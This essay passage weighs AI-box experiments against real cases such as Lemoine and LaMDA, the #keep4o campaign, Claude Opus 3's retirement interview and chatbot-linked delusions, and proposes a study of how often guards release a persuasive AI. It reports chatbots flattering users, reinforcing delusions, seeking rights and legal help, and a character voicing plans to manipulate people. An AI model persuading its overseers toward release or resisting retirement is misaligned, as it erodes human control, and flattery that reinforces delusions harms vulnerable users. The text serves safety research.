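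The secrecy had one scientific advantage, because the Reddit users could not try to help an experiment succeed without knowing they were in it. AI-box gatekeepers knew they were in an experiment, but they had agreed to take part. The Reddit users were also much easier to persuade in one respect, because they had asked to hear opposing arguments and lost nothing by admitting that one had convinced them.

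### How far a shift in opinion is from a release

Most of these experiments report an average shift, which cannot show how often a guard would give in. Suppose an AI moves people by an average of 14 points on a 100-point scale. If everyone moved 14 points, a guard who began at 5 would end at 19 and still refuse. If instead one person in seven moved from one end of the scale to the other and nobody else moved, the average would be about the same, but the AI would get past one guard in seven.

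*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports one figure that is closer to a release from the box. Of the people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to the various groups of humans. But someone who moved from 45 to 55 counts as a convert, and may not have had a firm opinion. Participants also hadn't promised to keep opposing the proposal and faced no consequences if they stopped.

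In some ways, the box trials were harder tests than the experiments. The gatekeepers had said they would refuse, and some risked hundreds or thousands of dollars, while participants in the donation experiments could give away at most a few dollars. The experiments could also understate the danger, because a boxed AI might have hours or months to persuade its guard instead of 14 minutes.

### A closer test

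A better experiment would keep the random assignment but measure how often people did something they had promised not to do. Organisers could give each participant control of £100 for a charity of their choice. Before the conversation, the participant would promise in writing to leave the money alone, and answer a sceptic's questions about why, as Hal Finney suggested for the AI box. Participants would receive the same fee whether or not they kept the promise.

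Pressing a button would be the equivalent of a release. For half the participants it would double the donation, and for the other half it would cancel it. Only the persuader would know which, and it would have to argue for pressing the button in both cases. The participant would know these rules. On average, pressing the button without being able to tell truth from lies would gain the charity nothing:

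½ × £200 + ½ × £0 = £100

The participant would face a choice like a real guard's, between a safe refusal and a possible benefit for which the AI's word is the only evidence. The AI and the money would be real, so nobody would have to pretend. Since the study would not mention boxed AI, nobody would press the button to warn the public about it. The only loss would be to a donation that the organisers had funded, so the study would not harm the participants.

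The organisers would randomly assign people to an AI, a skilled human or a neutral chat. The neutral chat would show how many people press the button out of curiosity. If 5% gave in to the human and 15% to the AI, the organisers would need about 141 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Donations for all three groups would cost about £42,300. But even if nobody in a group of 141 pressed the button, the true rate could still be as high as about 2%, and an AI that could try many times would be dangerous at that rate.

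Readers would also need to see the conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues published 24 of theirs. They withheld the others because many contained personal data and transcripts labelled with their results could help someone train a more persuasive AI. The organisers of the new test could ask participants beforehand for permission to publish, then remove personal details and release a random sample, so nobody could suspect them of picking flattering examples. Independent readers could check the unpublished conversations.

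A charity's loss of £100 is still far from a catastrophe, so the organisers could give some participants control of £10 and others £1,000 to see how quickly releases become rarer as the possible loss grows.

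## People persuaded by chatbots outside the laboratory

Outside the laboratory, people have risked more than a charity's £100 because of what a chatbot wrote to them. An engineer lost his job at Google after arguing that its chatbot was a person, and thousands of ChatGPT users signed a petition to keep a model they were fond of. Some writers treat such episodes as unplanned AI-box tests. For example, LessWrong's topic page on AI boxing lists a first-person essay from January 2023, *How it feels to have your mind hacked by an AI*, among the posts about trials and containment.

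An episode should meet four conditions to count as a box test:

1. Control: the person could give the system something it lacked, such as freedom, access or legal help.
2. Resolve: the person had decided beforehand not to give it.
3. Influence: the system's words changed the person's mind.
4. Action: the person then gave it, or tried to.

None of the best-known cases meets all four conditions, which are control, resolve, influence and action. A person with no control over the outcome can only be persuaded to change their beliefs. If they had not resolved to refuse, they may have been willing all along. Without evidence that the chatbot influenced them, they might have done the same thing anyway. And if they never acted, we have only their guess about what they would have done.

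### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

In autumn 2021 Blake Lemoine, a Google software engineer, signed up to test whether the company's chatbot system LaMDA produced discriminatory or hateful language. According to *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life* (Tiku, 2022), Lemoine noticed LaMDA writing about its rights and personhood and decided to ask more. They discussed Isaac Asimov's rule that a robot should protect its own existence unless this conflicts with human orders or safety, which Lemoine thought sounded like a rule for mechanical slaves. LaMDA asked him how a butler differs from a slave. When he answered that a butler gets paid, LaMDA replied that it needed no money because it was an AI. Lemoine said this apparent awareness of its own needs "led me down the rabbit hole".

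Lemoine, who was also an ordained Christian priest, told Tiku that he had concluded as a priest, not as a scientist, that LaMDA was a person. He had then tried to prove it by experiment. In April 2022 he sent Google executives a document called "Is LaMDA Sentient?", but the two who looked into his claims dismissed them. He invited a lawyer to represent LaMDA and complained about Google to a representative of the House Judiciary Committee. In June Google put him on paid leave for breaking its confidentiality policy. Before he lost access to his account, he wrote to a mailing list of 200 colleagues that LaMDA was sentient and asked them to take care of it, but nobody replied.

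Lemoine said that LaMDA wanted researchers to ask its consent before experimenting on it and wanted to be treated as an employee (Story, 2022, *The Curious Case of LaMDA, the AI that Claimed to Be Sentient*). *Google's suspended AI engineer corrects the record* (Lodewick, 2022) reports that he insisted LaMDA had asked for the lawyer and that he was "just the catalyst". Lemoine also said that Google had sent a cease-and-desist letter once the lawyer started making filings, which Google denied.

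Google fired Lemoine in July 2022, saying that he had persistently violated its employment and data security policies (*Google fires software engineer who claimed LaMDA AI chatbot is sentient*, Washington Examiner). The company also said that LaMDA had been through 11 reviews and that his claims were "wholly unfounded" (*Google fires researcher who claimed LaMDA AI was sentient*, Engadget). Lemoine did not change his mind, and told Ruggiero (2023) in an interview that the AI "has woken up".

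Lemoine took LaMDA's case to a lawyer and a newspaper, so Billy Brown's 1998 idea that an AI might plead in court or in the press no longer looks far-fetched. Lemoine could give LaMDA contact with the outside world, which it lacked, but nothing suggests that he could have released LaMDA itself. Although he had a duty of confidentiality, he had not resolved to refuse a chatbot's requests, and he came to think that helping was right.

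It is also unclear how much of the persuading LaMDA did. In the published transcript, *Is LaMDA Sentient*, Lemoine tells it that he is "generally assuming" it would like more people at Google to know that it is sentient, and asks whether this is true. LaMDA answers, "Absolutely." When Tiku asked whether it ever thought of itself as a person, it said no. Lemoine told her that LaMDA had given the answer she wanted because she had never treated it like a person. His explanation fits his own conversations just as well, since he spoke to LaMDA as if it were sentient and it agreed that it was.

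Google gave a rough count of the people who were not persuaded, which is unusual for such a case. It said that hundreds of researchers and engineers had talked with LaMDA and that nobody else had claimed it seemed alive (Michigan Public, 2022). That suggests that less than 1% were persuaded, although others may have been moved without saying so. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, one of the executives who dismissed Lemoine's claims, wrote in the Economist that while talking with LaMDA he had "felt the ground shift under my feet".

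### The author who understood the technology

When Lemoine's story appeared, the software engineer who wrote the 2023 essay thought Lemoine had gone mad. The engineer had studied AI safety for years, believed that advanced AI was the greatest threat to humanity's survival, and thought of language models as autocomplete. A few months later, the engineer visited a chatbot site that lets users invent characters and asked for an advanced AI designed to be a perfect girlfriend.

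Over several days of long conversations, the author fell in love with the character. It was witty and stood up to teasing, and it asked whether keeping it imprisoned for someone's entertainment was ethical. The author replied that they could do nothing without access to the system's code or weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. But the author began planning to bring the character back in a better system with a longer memory, trained on their saved conversations. The author writes that a truly advanced AI might have obtained its release.

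The author in this case came closest to a gatekeeper's resolve, having long believed that such systems could be dangerous and looked down on people who fell for them. The case is good evidence that understanding how a model works doesn't protect a person from becoming attached to it. But the author had no way to release anything and never carried out the plan. Their statement that they might have let a real AI out is a guess about their own behaviour, and Jonathan Freedman distrusted guesses of that kind.

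The author also helped the chatbot persuade them. When a reply made no sense, they had the site generate others and continued from the best one. In a controlled experiment, selecting replies in a similar way made a small model more persuasive. A reader complained that the author had ignored the character's contradictions and changed the subject whenever it wrote something odd. Another answered that this was not a mistake for someone who wanted to enjoy the illusion. A guard would have the opposite motive and should look for contradictions.

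The author had recently gone through a break-up and a depressing year at work, but warned readers not to explain the episode away on those grounds. The warning is fair, since people guarding an AI can go through similar difficulties. An employer could screen guards when hiring them and still not know what state they will be in two years later.

### The campaigns to keep GPT-4o

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model from May 2024 until 7 August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed the older model for most users. People protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI restored the model for paying users within days. OpenAI (2026) explains that some of these users had wanted more time to adapt and preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth". In the same announcement, on 29 January 2026, OpenAI said it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February because only 0.1% of users still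 chose it each day, and this time it did not reverse its decision.

The campaign has continued. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) called the retirement a "calculated breach of trust". *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that some users were trying to recreate the model themselves, much as the essay's author had planned to recreate the character. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, describes a vigil of some thirty people outside OpenAI's headquarters, with hundreds of paper cranes, and a petition with 23,930 signatures by 11 October. Campaigners first asked OpenAI to bring the model back, then to publish its weights, and finally only to promise not to delete it. Software developers can still use GPT-4o, but Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January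 14* (2026) reports that this access will end in January 2027.

Two studies examined what the campaigners wrote. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 posts from only 381 accounts during the first protest in August 2025. About 27% expressed a personal bond with the model, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical purposes, though people may exaggerate their feelings in public. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts up to March 2026 and found that people also disputed whether the newer models were adequate replacements and whether OpenAI's decisions were reasonable. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) interprets the campaign as grief rather than a rational assessment of what users had lost. That seems too simple, since someone who had built a business around GPT-4o had an ordinary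 reason to object.

Some critics saw the campaign as a sign of danger. According to Wu, an OpenAI employee known online as roon called GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model" in November 2025. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* describes the argument that the model catered so well to people's preferences that they resisted its retirement. If that is right, GPT-4o stayed available for six more months partly because of how it had talked to people, even if it had no goal of staying available.

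People also fight for products that cannot talk. In 1985 Coca-Cola replaced its recipe, then restored the old one after 79 days of complaints. A campaign to save a product therefore doesn't show that the product persuaded anyone to save it. GPT-4o's users had also never resolved to resist it. OpenAI had decided to withdraw the model and had the power to do so, but in August 2025 it gave in to pressure from customers, not to persuasion by GPT-4o. A company may find it harder to switch off a popular system than to refuse a request from a confined one, because a popular system has many customers to speak up for it, while a boxed AI with one guard has none.

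量子位 also describes a smaller episode at Anthropic, which interviews its models before retiring them. In its interview, Claude Opus 3 wrote that it would like to keep writing down its thoughts, and a few weeks later Anthropic gave it a blog. The staff controlled something the model lacked and provided it in response to what the model wrote. But Anthropic had asked for the model's views and had no policy of refusing, and a blog is a much smaller concession than freedom.

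### Delusions during long conversations

The most serious reports concern people who became delusional, or whose delusions grew worse, during long exchanges with a chatbot. Families began to sue OpenAI in August 2025, and plaintiffs filed seven more suits in November. According to 量子位's summary, the November plaintiffs accuse GPT-4o of manipulating users' emotions over long conversations. Some of the suits concern people who died by suicide. People in that kind of crisis are in a different position from an AI-box gatekeeper, and their need for help matters more than what their cases show about persuasion. The complaints are allegations, but litigation can make complete chat logs available for both sides to argue over, which has never happened with a secret AI-box trial.

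One of the November plaintiffs had already told his story to Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman, who reported it in The New York Times in August 2025. The man, a Canadian with no history of mental illness, talked with ChatGPT for about 300 hours over three weeks and came to believe he had discovered a revolutionary mathematical theory. He asked more than 50 times whether this was real, and the chatbot kept reassuring him. He wrote to government agencies to warn them of the dangers he thought he had found. He stopped believing in the theory after he described it to a different chatbot, which told him it was almost certainly wrong.

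His repeated doubts are the closest thing in these reports to a gatekeeper's resistance, although he hadn't set out to refuse anything and ChatGPT gained nothing from his letters. The way his belief ended supports giving a guard a colleague outside the conversation, since he had made his many earlier checks nearly always with the system that was misleading him.

Doctors have begun to publish cases too. *"You're Not Crazy"* (2025), by Joseph Pierre and colleagues, describes a 26-year-old woman who came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. Her chat logs show that it encouraged the belief. She had never been psychotic before, but she was short of sleep and taking prescribed stimulants, either of which can contribute to psychosis. She recovered with treatment, but the psychosis returned three months later, after she had stopped the medication, restarted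 the stimulants and continued her long chatbot sessions. Even though her doctors knew her history and could read the logs, nobody can say how much the chatbot contributed.

OpenAI has acknowledged part of the problem. *Helping people when they need it most* admits that the company's systems had sometimes not behaved as intended in sensitive situations, and names long conversations as something to improve. A later OpenAI post adds that signs of risk can be subtle and spread across many messages. Signs that a guard was slowly giving way could be just as subtle and spread out, so a supervisor who read only a sample of the AI's replies might see nothing wrong.

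### How the cases score

| Case | Control | Resolve | Influence | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lemoine and LaMDA | Partly: publicity and a lawyer, but not release | No, only a duty of confidentiality | Yes, though he asked leading questions | Yes |
| Author of the 2023 essay | No | Partly: a long-held fear of advanced AI | Yes | No, only plans |
| GPT-4o campaigners | Partly: money and public pressure | No | Partly: work and freedom of choice also mattered | Yes |
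| Anthropic and Claude Opus 3 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| People with reported delusions | Usually nothing the system had asked for | No, though one man often voiced doubts | Partly: illness, drugs or lack of sleep may also contribute | Sometimes |

The AI-box trials were surprising because the gatekeepers had resolved not to let the AI out, and such resolve is what these cases most clearly lack. Most of these people had sought out the conversation, or at least enjoyed it, and nobody had asked them to guard against it.

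An ordinary workplace exchange could meet all four conditions. Suppose a company tells an employee not to give an AI agent a certain password. The agent asks for it, the employee refuses, the agent explains why its task requires it, and the employee hands it over. Companies that use AI agents keep logs, so they could search them for such exchanges and count the refusals as well.

### What a small share of a very large number means

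OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that, in a given week, about 0.07% of active ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had said that month that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. On that basis, the estimates come to about 560,000 people for psychosis or mania and 1.2 million for each of the other two groups. The groups overlap, so we can't add the figures together.

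These numbers are large enough to justify action by a developer, but they count people who show signs of distress, whatever the cause. The World Health Organization estimates that roughly one person in 300 has schizophrenia, several times the 0.07% that OpenAI reports for psychosis and mania combined. Any service with hundreds of millions of users will include many people who were already ill. To find out whether ChatGPT makes psychosis more common, researchers would have to compare its users with similar people who don't use it.

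The estimates are also uncertain because the signs are rare. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose that 0.03% of users really show signs of psychosis or mania, and that a detector catches 80% of them but wrongly flags one in 2,200 of everyone else. It would flag

0.0003 × 0.8 + 0.9997 ÷ 2,200 ≈ 0.0007

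or about 0.07% of users, and nearly two-thirds of them would be false alarms.

The figures say even less about a guard, because most people use ChatGPT for short practical tasks. Suppose that only one user in 100 has long personal conversations with it, and that everyone in the attached 0.15% belongs to this group. The rate of attachment among people who talk to it at length would then be

0.0015 ÷ 0.01 = 0.15

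or 15%. A guard's job consists of long conversations, so the 0.15% for all users could be far too low. It could also be far too high, because an employer can choose guards carefully, limit their hours and warn them about what the AI wants. And becoming attached to a chatbot is still a long way from releasing a dangerous one.

A huge number of users also guarantees some extraordinary stories. If a billion people each had one conversation a week, and only one conversation in ten million ended with somebody doing something drastic, there would be 100 such cases every week. Newspapers could report a new one every day even if the risk to each user were tiny. Uneventful conversations, like those of Lemoine's colleagues who talked to LaMDA and went back to work, don't make the news.

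Prior vulnerability makes these stories even harder to interpret. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* cites experts who warn that chatbots can reinforce harmful thinking, especially in people with a history of mental health problems. If chatbots affect mainly such people, a facility could reduce the risk by choosing and supporting its guards well. But the Canadian had no such history. Lemoine had worked at Google for seven years, and a former head of its AI ethics team called him the company's conscience, so an employer looking for conscientious guards might well have hired him.

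### Influence without intent

Most of these systems were probably not trying to obtain anything, which makes the cases poor analogues of the AI-box experiment, where the AI player spends hours pursuing a goal. Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, describe Lemoine as inadvertently persuaded, since Google never meant LaMDA to convince him that it was sentient. Their definition of AI persuasion does not require intent, because it is hard to know whether to ascribe intent to such a system.

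These cases are arguably more worrying because the systems won devotion by accident. A system that set out to win it could presumably do better. OpenAI's experience supports this, because it shows how much training can change a model's effect on people. In April 2025 an update unintentionally made GPT-4o so flattering that it endorsed plainly dangerous decisions, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Six months later the company trained ChatGPT to discourage dependence, and it estimates that undesirable replies on that subject fell by about 80%. A developer, or an AI that influenced its own training, could train a model to encourage dependence instead.

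This argument has a limit, because accidental influence has an advantage over deliberate influence. The chatbots in these cases mostly gave people what they had come for, such as company, praise or a sense of discovery. A boxed AI must eventually ask for the one thing its guard has resolved to refuse, and the request may make the guard suspicious of everything before it, much as covert persuasion put users off the chatbot in the eight-week experiment.

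Requests don't always have this effect, though. Lemoine believed that LaMDA was asking him for a lawyer, and he found one for it. When the character in the 2023 essay objected to its confinement, the author felt ashamed and started planning a better home for it. The attachment ended by accident, when the author restarted the conversation with the same opening prompt and the character this time wrote cheerfully about manipulating people and putting AI in charge of the world. A system that was really trying to get out would have had good reason to hide this.
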